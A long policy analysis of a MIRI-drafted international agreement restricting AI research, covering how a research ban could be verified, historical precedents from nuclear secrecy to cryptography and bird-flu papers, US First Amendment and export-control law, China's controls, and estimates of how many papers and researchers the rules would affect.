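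Another option is to let monitored chips run only approved models. Officials would have to decide which models couldn't do useful AI research, but no test can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Developers can try to remove the relevant skills or train a model to refuse such work, but Scher says these methods are still unreliable.

Researchers have made progress on the more basic problem of checking whether a data centre ran the model it declared. According to MIRI, Naci Cankaya showed in 2026 that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly on different hardware if they know enough about the original set-up. Inspectors would still have to find out whether someone had used the model for banned research.

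All these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. The draft deliberately leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and some capable models can run on less. To detect AI research on these smaller clusters, governments would have to lower the limit, perhaps until it covered equipment that many people own. MIRI wanted to restrict research partly to avoid lowering the limit that far.

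### What governments could still enforce

A rule against open publication would be the easiest to enforce. Most researchers publish through a few archives, conferences and code-sharing sites, and officials can read what they publish. Pre-publication review could stop some dangerous papers before anyone copied them. But the rule would do little to slow the leading companies, which already keep their most valuable methods secret.

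Governments could also check much of the research inside large companies. They know where the companies are, and auditors, code reviews and inspections of large training runs would make large-scale violations risky. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find undeclared projects. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify overall, and several of the technical tools he describes still need a lot of development.

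No inspection system is likely to find every small group, especially if AI does most of the group's work. MIRI wanted research limits because limits on chips might fail as algorithms improved. But once AI can do the research, inspectors can check those research limits only if they know where the chips are. Governments would therefore need to track chips closely before a research ban had much chance of working. Barnett warns that governments may not be able to tell when it is too late, and recommends starting while the burden is still fairly small.

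## Earlier controls on research, and what US law allows

Governments and scientists have tried to limit dangerous research before. Scher and colleagues cite several of these attempts in the draft agreement, mainly to show that Article VIII has precedents. They write less about how well the earlier controls worked, and they omit some of the closest parallels, including the 2011 bird-flu papers and the US National Security Agency's review of cryptography research.

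### Fission and the atomic bomb

In early 1939, physicists realised that splitting uranium atoms might start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish their measurements, so that Germany could not use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published in Nature that spring. Within weeks, German physicists wrote to their government about atomic explosives.

Secrecy held better once the war had begun. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of US law co-written by Scher of MIRI, dates the first withheld papers to about February 1940. These included the graphite result that might have corrected Germany's mistake. Later that year the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission, and American journal editors agreed to send it what they received. Authors could cooperate without losing credit, because the journals recorded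 when each paper arrived. In January 1941 the *Physical Review* received a paper on the discovery of plutonium, which it printed in 1946.

But the silence itself gave something away. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject altogether. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. (Soviet spies had already sent similar warnings, so his letter may not have been decisive.)

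A public ban on AI research wouldn't alert anyone in quite this way, since everyone would know about it. A rival could still learn where to look from a sudden gap in papers on one narrow topic. Officials could disguise the gap by holding back papers on neighbouring topics, but that would do more damage to science.

After the war, Congress made secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, almost all information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. The law was easier to enforce because most people with the relevant knowledge worked for the government or its contractors. Prosecutions are rare. Mark and Scher explain that officials often prefer to deal with leaks quietly,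 because a trial might reveal more secrets.

The law didn't stop other countries for long. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949. Britain, which lost access to American data under the 1946 Act, tested its own bomb in 1952. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory hired physicists with new doctorates and no access to nuclear secrets and asked them to design a bomb. They produced a credible design from public sources in less than three years.

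They couldn't have built it without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Mark and Scher point out that nine states have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any other group having one, but they concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this. MIRI's plan would treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. The comparison supports its emphasis on hardware, but bomb designers can't keep cutting the uranium they need to a third each year. If AI researchers can do that with computing, secrecy about methods matters more than it did for bombs, and nuclear history offers little evidence that such secrecy can last for decades.

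### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep a private person's invention secret. The Patent Office screens each application and sends those that raise security concerns to a defence agency. If the agency's head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to discuss the invention. Officials must renew the order every year in peacetime. An inventor who ignores it can lose the patent and go to prison.

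The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's figures.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web page that has evidently been updated since, gives a total of 6,543 secrecy orders in 2025, with 102 new orders and 30 lifted. Those numbers are consistent with the official figures for 2024.

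The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so even in 2024 only about one in 1,700 led to a secrecy order. Most of the affected inventors work for the government or its contractors and expect secrecy.

The few private inventors have a harder time. They can't find out beforehand what is likely to trigger a secrecy order, because the current list of sensitive subjects is classified (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The most recent public list, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, but a congressional committee found in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real", and few go to court. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the orders have slowed any technology, since the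 inventions stay hidden.

A more basic problem with the Act as a model for AI is that it applies only to people who want patents. A researcher who posts a training method online without applying for one is never screened. Nestor adds that patent reforms in 2013 gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before filing, so a secrecy order may arrive after the invention is public. Something similar happened in 1987, when the Patent Office ordered three scientists at Israel's Weizmann Institute to keep secret a method of proving identity that they had already presented at conferences. It soon withdrew the order.

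### Cryptography

Cryptography is probably the closest precedent for AI algorithms, because the dangerous thing was a method that researchers could write down in a few pages and anyone with an ordinary computer could use.

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work in cryptography. In 1976 and 1977, academics in the United States published ways for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. British government cryptographers had discovered the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but this didn't stop the academics from finding them independently.

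The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, worried that academic papers would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing. Many did, and the agency asked for few changes. But authors could refuse, and a single leak could make a withheld paper public. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online. Academic cryptography grew quickly during these years.

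Export rules on encryption had more effect. The US government classed strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could normally export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. In January 1997, a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. Many American companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker version at home too.

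Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad in 1991 despite US export controls. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which people could legally send overseas. In late 1996 the government moved most encryption from the weapons list to milder commercial controls, and from 2000 people only had to notify officials to export published code.

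Scher and colleagues say the weapons rules prevented broader private development and use of cryptography until 1996, which overstates the rules' effect. The rules delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, but they never prohibited its use inside the United States and did little to slow research. They also left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption.

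### Genetic engineering and bird flu

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. They continued to prohibit a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made similar rules compulsory for the researchers it funded.

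Nearly everyone complied with the limits on recombinant DNA research. The field was small, and most American laboratories in it depended on NIH money. The rules delayed some experiments by months or years but didn't delay the technology much. By 1978, scientists had used it to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as the feared accidents failed to happen.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop research, but they agreed only to a short pause and expected to continue once they had better precautions. They also restricted experiments rather than publication. MIRI would ask AI researchers to give up their main line of work, perhaps for the rest of their careers.

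The bird-flu dispute was about publication. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board couldn't force anyone to comply, but the journals delayed publication, and flu researchers paused similar work, eventually for a year.

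Officials looked for a workable way to give the full papers only to people who needed them, such as health authorities watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds, but couldn't find one. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its mind, backing publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government went further than the American one and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to Science. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

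The dispute delayed publication by several months and gave the research worldwide publicity. Withholding funding was more effective. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it didn't resume for three years. The difficulty of sharing the papers selectively also matters for MIRI's plan, because safety researchers might need to read about a restricted method and the draft agreement has no procedure for giving it to them.

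### Paying scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994 to pay these scientists for civilian research. Tens of thousands took part voluntarily. Russia left in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

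There is some evidence that this changed what scientists were willing to do, though nobody can count the weapons it prevented. In 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of about 600 Russian scientists. Roughly 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so.

MIRI could make more of this precedent than it does. The draft agreement cites the centre mainly to support tracking where researchers work. It mentions incentives as a complement to penalties, but none of its articles requires governments to pay anyone. AI researchers would cost much more than unpaid Soviet physicists did. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would cost $5 billion a year. The United States and China could afford that together, and the payments would raise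 none of the constitutional problems of a ban on publishing.

### Bans before publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to restrict freedom of speech or of the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which is a government order that stops people from saying or publishing something. Unlike punishment after publication, a prior restraint keeps the information from reaching the public.

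In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't be sure publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this standard as the test a ban on AI papers would have to pass. They conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* presents their study as a starting point because it was a mentored project outside the Technical Governance Team's expertise.

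MIRI's argument clearly fits the part of the test that concerns irreparable harm, because extinction can't be undone, but it fits the other parts less well. A paper on a better optimizer doesn't hurt anyone directly, since other people would first have to read it, obtain chips, combine the optimizer with many other methods and train a dangerous model. The argument is even harder to make for gradual progress. If it takes 11 papers to cut training costs by two-thirds, the government would have to suppress all 11, but it could hardly show that any one of them would cause a disaster.

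The strongest precedent for the government is United States v. The Progressive. In 1979 a small political magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the information was "born secret". Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that wrongly stopping it would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war that ended everyone's rights.

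Judge Warren, a federal judge, accepted reasoning very close to MIRI's about a small chance of extinction. But his order lasted only about six months, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information. No higher court ruled on it, and Warren's decision doesn't bind other judges. He also knew that hydrogen bombs existed and what they could do. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

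Congress could try to avoid the rule against prior restraint by letting people publish and punishing them afterwards. Such a law would still single out speech by its subject, so courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. A ban on anything that might "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence would be easy to attack as too broad, or too vague for researchers to follow.

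The government could cite in its favour Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to teach peaceful negotiation to foreign terrorist groups and accepted officials' predictions about how the groups might misuse the lessons. Mark and Scher think this could help regulators who need to act against future harms. It would help much less with restricting journals, because the case concerned training given directly to listed organisations, whereas an AI paper is published for anyone to read. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently.

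### Computer code as speech

Much AI research consists of code as well as prose, and the courts have treated code differently. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. According to an article in Lawfare, the State Department refused to let him export either the program or the academic paper describing it. He sued, and a district court held that both were speech.

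In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Bernstein's source code was protected, because programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another. The panel also objected to the licensing system, which gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no effective review by a judge. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The decision therefore doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning may persuade them.

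Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export the printed chapter containing the code but not the electronic version. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

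Since then, courts have often upheld restrictions aimed at what a program does, such as unlocking copy-protected films. A court would therefore probably give an academic paper on a new training method the most protection and a working program somewhat less. Model weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect them to receive little or no protection because people don't use billions of numbers to discuss ideas. The Lawfare article on Bernstein argues that nobody has a general constitutional right to distribute weights, but another Lawfare article argues that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. Trevino and Nikolich were still examining the question in *Securing the Weights* in April 2026, and the Supreme Court has not answered it.

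MIRI's draft leaves released weights alone and is meant to stop the spread of methods, even though the Constitution protects methods more strongly than weights.

### What export rules leave out

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use existing export controls to contain restricted research. Under these controls, an American company may need a licence even to explain a controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States, because the law treats this as a "deemed export".

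The main US export regulations exclude published information and fundamental research. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to restrict. A 1985 presidential directive set the broader policy that the government should leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and should classify work that national security requires it to control.

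So the same training method could need a licence while a company kept it secret and become exempt once the company lawfully published it. That makes sense for a rule meant to protect an American advantage, since a foreign rival can read a public paper anyway. The exemption doesn't suit MIRI's purpose, because publication is part of what MIRI wants to prevent. Officials would have to rewrite the exclusions, and lawyers would then challenge the changes under the First Amendment.

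The US government kept the exclusion when it first tried to control model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced that companies would need a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. Anyone could still publish weights. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

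A year later, the Trump administration used export controls much more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns.

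The government had restricted access to a product, not publication of a method, but the episode showed that officials could shut down two leading models almost overnight without a new law, and could do so selectively. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Bernstein in the 1990s, objected that other companies' models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls. It argued that the government had repeatedly singled out Anthropic after the company refused some military and surveillance uses of its models. Whatever the motive, a power to ban research on short notice would be open to the same suspicion.

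### China's controls

Chinese courts don't enforce any equivalent of the First Amendment against the government, so China could probably impose a publication limit more easily than the US could. It hasn't done so so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a July 2026 speech, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

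In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. China already has a catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), it has one list of technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances and a much longer list of technologies that they can export only with restrictions.

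Under the proposal, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), but Beijing wants more control when a company licenses the underlying technology or runs it on servers abroad. Days after the proposal, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, interprets the plan as a signal that Beijing could shut off open releases but is not doing so now.

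If China adopts these controls, it will have a way, which the United States lacks, to stop some releases of model weights. But the controls are designed to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, and they wouldn't stop researchers from sharing methods within China. No government appears to have a public rule that forbids researchers to publish general methods for training AI.

### Funding, training runs and papers

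The US government's chances of defending a research restriction in court would depend heavily on how it imposed the restriction. It has the most freedom when deciding what to fund. It could refuse to fund work on distributed training, for example, because researchers have no right to a grant. It would have a weaker case if it paid for the research and then censored the results. In 1991, a federal court struck down a contract that required Stanford researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary findings about an artificial heart. The government also cannot normally use a grant to control what someone says outside the funded project.

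People who choose secret government work can give up more of their right to publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. Aschenbrenner's national project could use similar contracts, so it would raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban covering every researcher in the country. But neither grants nor government contracts would cover most research at private AI companies.

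A limit on large training runs would apply to those companies. The government could defend a FLOP cap as a rule about conduct, because training uses chips and electricity and the cap applies whatever the model will say. If a company replied that it trains models to produce speech, courts would probably ask whether the cap served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, which is easier to show than a direct and immediate danger. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept that preventing AI risks is an important purpose. They also think Congress would need to pass a new law, because judges are reluctant to let agencies claim such large powers under old ones.

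Legally, a ban on research falls somewhere between a cap and a publication limit. Governments already restrict experiments on people, animals and dangerous germs. But an AI researcher may need only a computer and a notebook, and a rule prohibiting certain calculations would look much more like a rule against ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment will protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

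The government could almost certainly decline to fund a hypothetical optimizer that halves training costs. With a suitable law, it could probably also keep developers from using the optimizer in training runs above a FLOP limit. But it would have great difficulty stopping the inventor from posting a paper about it.

Prepublication review would have a better chance in court than a flat ban if Congress included the safeguards that courts require for licensing speech. Officials would need clear standards and short deadlines, researchers would need access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The draft agreement does not set a deadline for decisions or give researchers a way to appeal them.

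### Whether a treaty could change the answer

A treaty would not override the First Amendment. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Supreme Court refused to let the government use an international agreement to deny American civilians abroad a jury trial. The leading opinion said that no agreement with another country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. The Court repeated the point in 1988, when it struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies in Washington. The government had defended the ban partly as a duty under international law.

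A treaty could still help the government defend a ban in court. It would be evidence that many countries considered the danger real, and it would make the ban more effective. The order against The Progressive lost its purpose when someone else published the information. If China and most other countries also restricted a method, American officials could argue more plausibly that stopping an American journal from publishing the method would keep it from spreading.

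Congress would probably have to pass laws before the treaty's research rules could bind individual Americans. Those laws would face the same constitutional tests, and a court might object if they let an international official immediately change what counts as a crime. The Director-General's emergency powers would therefore be hard to apply in the United States.

American negotiators would probably ask for an exception. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it rejected the covenant's ban on war propaganda wherever the ban conflicted with free speech. A similar reservation to MIRI's agreement would let American researchers publish what Chinese researchers could not. China might accept that if strict limits on chips and training remained in place, or it might demand the same freedom.

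## What research would stop, and who would bear the cost

A treaty reservation might let American researchers publish freely, but a ban on the research itself would still leave many of them with nothing new to publish. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities and cost industry and financial markets money. They hope the research rules would do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but they don't estimate the damage to AI research. Published counts of papers allow a rough estimate, with some guesses about how officials would interpret Article VIII.

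### How many papers the rules would cover

Researchers posted 136,823 new computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, according to the archive's *Article statistics for 2025*. Many had nothing to do with machine learning. *The Pulse of AI Research*, a personal data project, covers 105,983 papers from four AI-related categories over the 15 months to March 2026, or about 85,000 a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* classes 40.9% of computer science publications in 2024 as AI, and applying that share to the 2025 arXiv total gives a lower estimate of about 56,000.

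There are fewer conference papers than preprints, but they have passed peer review. NeurIPS (2025) reported 5,290 accepted papers, and ICLR (2026), another of the largest machine-learning conferences, reported 5,357. Most of these papers are also on arXiv, so adding them to the preprint total would count them twice.

The table estimates what share of this work the rules would restrict. It takes each subject's share of research from *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, in which a forum user called root sorted 19,658 ICLR submissions by main subject. The last two columns are guesses about how much of each subject officials would restrict under a narrow and a broad reading of the rules. Under the narrow reading, they would restrict only new methods for training general-purpose systems. Under the broad reading, which follows the commentary on Article VIII, they would restrict anything that might make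 AI cheaper or more capable.

| Main subject | Share of submissions | Restricted under narrow reading (guess) | Restricted under broad reading (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models, including language models | 20.15% | 30% | 80% |
| Vision, audio and multimodal applications | 17.59% | 0% | 40% |
| Generative models | 9.36% | 10% | 80% |
| Alignment, fairness and safety | 7.69% | 0% | 20% |
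| Datasets and benchmarks | 7.61% | 0% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.57% | 20% | 80% |
| Representation learning | 5.23% | 20% | 80% |
| Optimization | 4.50% | 50% | 80% |
| Explainable AI | 3.50% | 0% | 20% |
| Physics and other sciences | 2.35% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 15.45% | 10% | 40% |

On these guesses, the narrow reading covers about 13% of machine-learning papers and the broad reading about 55%.

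| Papers in a year | Total | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, higher count | 85,000 | 11,000 | 47,000 |
| Preprints, lower count | 56,000 | 7,400 | 31,000 |
| NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 | 10,647 | 1,400 | 5,900 |

ICLR probably attracts more work on general methods than arXiv does, so the preprint figures may be too high. But ICLR submissions rose by 68% in a year, and any count from 2025 is already out of date.

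PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) offers a partial check on the broad reading. It found signs of language or foundation models in 41.8% of the conference's posters. Restricting all work of that kind, and nothing else, would affect about 35,000 preprints a year. Conferences would still have many papers on other subjects. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that language models had become the leading topic at ICLR, NeurIPS and a third large conference by 2025, but that many papers still covered older subjects such as graph neural networks.

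Even the narrow figure may overstate what officials would ban, because Article VIII covers only methods that help "significantly" or "dramatically". If one paper in ten met that standard, which is another guess, the ban would stop about 1,100 preprints and 140 conference papers a year. But researchers couldn't be sure beforehand whether their papers met it. If everyone working on general training methods asked for a ruling, the Research Controls division would have to issue about 45 every working day. Under the broad reading, the division would have to issue nearly 190.

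The restrictions could plausibly stop anywhere from about 1% of machine-learning papers to more than half, depending mostly on how officials interpret a few words in one article of the proposal. The number of papers also doesn't measure the value lost. Some researchers would find other good problems to work on, and many of the lost papers would have had little influence. But officials would probably most want to stop the few papers that mattered most to the field.

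### What people could still do

The draft would still allow most everyday uses of AI, because people could keep running existing models. Governments could reduce the cost to owners of moving chips into monitored facilities by offering to buy the chips or subsidise the owners' electricity.

Training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP would stay legal without approval. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on a billion word fragments takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.5% of that limit. A hospital could still adapt an existing model to its own records, and a student could still train a modest model from scratch.

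The agreement would therefore affect people who use today's methods much less than people who invent general methods and everyone who would have benefited from the next ones.

### Universities and students

ICLR had 21,674 reviewers in 2026, most of them presumably active researchers. If their work covers the same mix of subjects as the submissions, about 2,800 of them would have to change direction under the narrow reading and about 12,000 under the broad one. Scher and colleagues expect that some technical experts would lose their jobs.

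A ban on methods would affect university researchers more than a cap on computing would. Most academic experiments would fit easily under the cap, but professors couldn't run any that used a banned method. Companies could keep earning money from existing models, whereas an academic who can't publish has little to show an employer or a grant agency.

The ban on teaching Banned Research would presumably still let a lecturer explain how transformers work, because Article VIII restricts improvements. Graduate students would have a bigger problem, because the Director-General could restrict a subject in a day, partway through a doctorate that often takes five years. The university might then be unable to examine the thesis or put it in a library. Cautious students would avoid any subject close to a restricted one, including subjects that officials never intended to restrict.

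The hardware rules would also affect scientists outside AI departments. Under the draft, covered chip clusters include "every supercomputer", and governments should avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. Many university supercomputers combine both kinds of hardware and run climate or physics simulations alongside AI. Those universities might have to split up their machines or accept inspectors. Governments could also use gentler checks at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues mainly mean military and intelligence data centres.

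### Small companies and developers of open models

Much open AI development happens outside universities and large companies. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 206,880 of them had at least ten stars, the site's equivalent of "likes". On Hugging Face, people uploaded nearly 1.2 million models that year, more than three times as many as in 2023. Google and Meta's combined share of the site's downloads has fallen from large to fairly small.

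Most uploading of open models could probably continue, since many uploads are small adaptations of existing models. But developers couldn't replace those models with much better ones, so everyone adapting an open model would have to build on the same ageing set. The gap between the best open and closed models would be hard to close. Companies that had already trained a leading model would keep it, and new competitors couldn't legally train their own.

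The rules would also be expensive for a small company whose work fell between the two limits. A training run at the lower limit takes about 2,800 H100-hours, which costs about $7,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Any larger run would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, and the inspection could easily cost more than the training. A large company could spread that expense over many projects.

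*Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examines what a company gains when outsiders build on its papers. Doubling the amount of this follow-on research raised the original authors' chance of publishing again from about 50% to 59%, and the chance of a patent five or more years later from about 30% to 37%. Researchers were also more likely to stay with the company. Although these estimates cover corporate science in general, and AI companies already keep their best methods secret, they suggest that a publication limit would hurt authors as well as readers.

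### Chip designers

The restrictions on chip research could do the most damage outside AI. Article II defines AI chips as chips designed primarily for AI, but also includes GPUs and NPUs. GPUs also draw the graphics in video games, and NPUs are the small AI processors in many phones and laptops. Read literally, Article VIII would restrict research on making any of them faster or more efficient. Scher and colleagues note that the definition needs to be more precise, but they also worry about consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, so exempting consumer products in a later draft would be difficult.

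Chip manufacturing research is even harder to separate by use. A manufacturer that learns to make smaller transistors for AI chips can usually use the same process to make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment. Restricting every such advance would hurt the whole electronics industry, but exempting advances with other uses would exempt most of the progress that matters for AI chips.

Users would also keep paying for inefficient hardware. Stanford HAI puts the power demand of all AI systems through 2024 at about 9,400 megawatts, comparable to the electricity consumption of Switzerland. Under the draft, people could use existing models without limit, but engineers couldn't freely develop chips that ran them on less power. Officials could reduce this expense by classifying efficiency research as Controlled instead of Banned.

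### Scientists who rely on general models

MIRI's hope of doing almost no damage to other fields depends on separating scientific applications from general AI. That was easier when each field built its own tools, but even then the tools often used general methods. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on attention, the central operation of the transformer. Biologists could keep using AlphaFold 2 under the draft, but they couldn't count on language research to produce another method as useful to them as attention.

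General-purpose models have also begun to replace specialised ones in medicine and mathematics. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4, with careful prompting, beat Google's specially trained medical model Med-PaLM 2 on questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with two systems built for mathematics. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard with general-purpose language models, and models have since gone well beyond competition problems.

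The draft's exemption for applications would protect less scientific progress as general-purpose models get better at science. It would let a team improve a program that only reads X-rays. But if the best medical assistant is a general-purpose model, improving its medical reasoning may also improve its reasoning about everything else, including AI research, so the exemption might not cover that work.

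The AI-related share of natural science research gives a rough indication of how much scientists would lose. The United Nations University (UNU), in its summary of the same Stanford report, puts that share at 5.8% to 8.8%, after growth of 26% in 2025. This includes specialised tools as well as general-purpose models. Most natural science is evidently still published without AI as a main subject or method.

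In a larger study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that science had changed less than people might expect. They analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and the life sciences, looking for breaks in trends after language models became widely available in late 2022. About 1,070 of the 14,484 words they tested had clearly changed in frequency, but the range of topics and the structure of papers mostly followed earlier trends.

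Bekkerman and colleagues measured how scientists write, which is a poor guide to how they make discoveries. A laboratory could use AI to choose every experiment and still produce an ordinary-looking paper. The study's data also end in 2025, before the latest models. The study does suggest that most fields could carry on with the AI they have, which supports MIRI on this point. The larger loss would be treatments, materials and proofs that scientists would have found with better models. Nobody can count those in advance, but they are unlikely to be negligible given how quickly general-purpose models are improving.

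### Safety research

Safety researchers would have mixed feelings about the draft, because it would restrict some of their work while giving them more time. Officials could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no similar exemption for new methods. If alignment, fairness and safety make up the same share of machine-learning preprints as they do at ICLR (7.69%), researchers post about 6,500 preprints on these topics a year. Under the broad reading in the table, the draft would restrict about 1,300 of them.

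That number rests on a guess that a fifth of safety papers might also raise capability. Nobody appears to have counted, but there are important examples. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them interested in safety, showed how to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original, which had 175 billion. The method made models more obedient and much more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

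Interpretability research has also contributed to capabilities research. Anthropic researchers identified small circuits in transformers, called induction heads, that continue a pattern seen earlier in a text. A Stanford group then used tests based on these circuits to help design H3, an alternative to the transformer meant to handle long texts with less computation. The draft might have allowed the original research but prohibited its use in designing H3.

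MIRI could fairly answer that these examples support its case. If a result makes AI much more capable, calling it safety research doesn't make it safe to publish. But making a model safer often requires knowing how it learns, and the same knowledge helps people train better models. If officials blocked all such work, mostly testing, policy and mathematical theory would remain, and some of the theory might be risky too, as MIRI itself thought in 2018.

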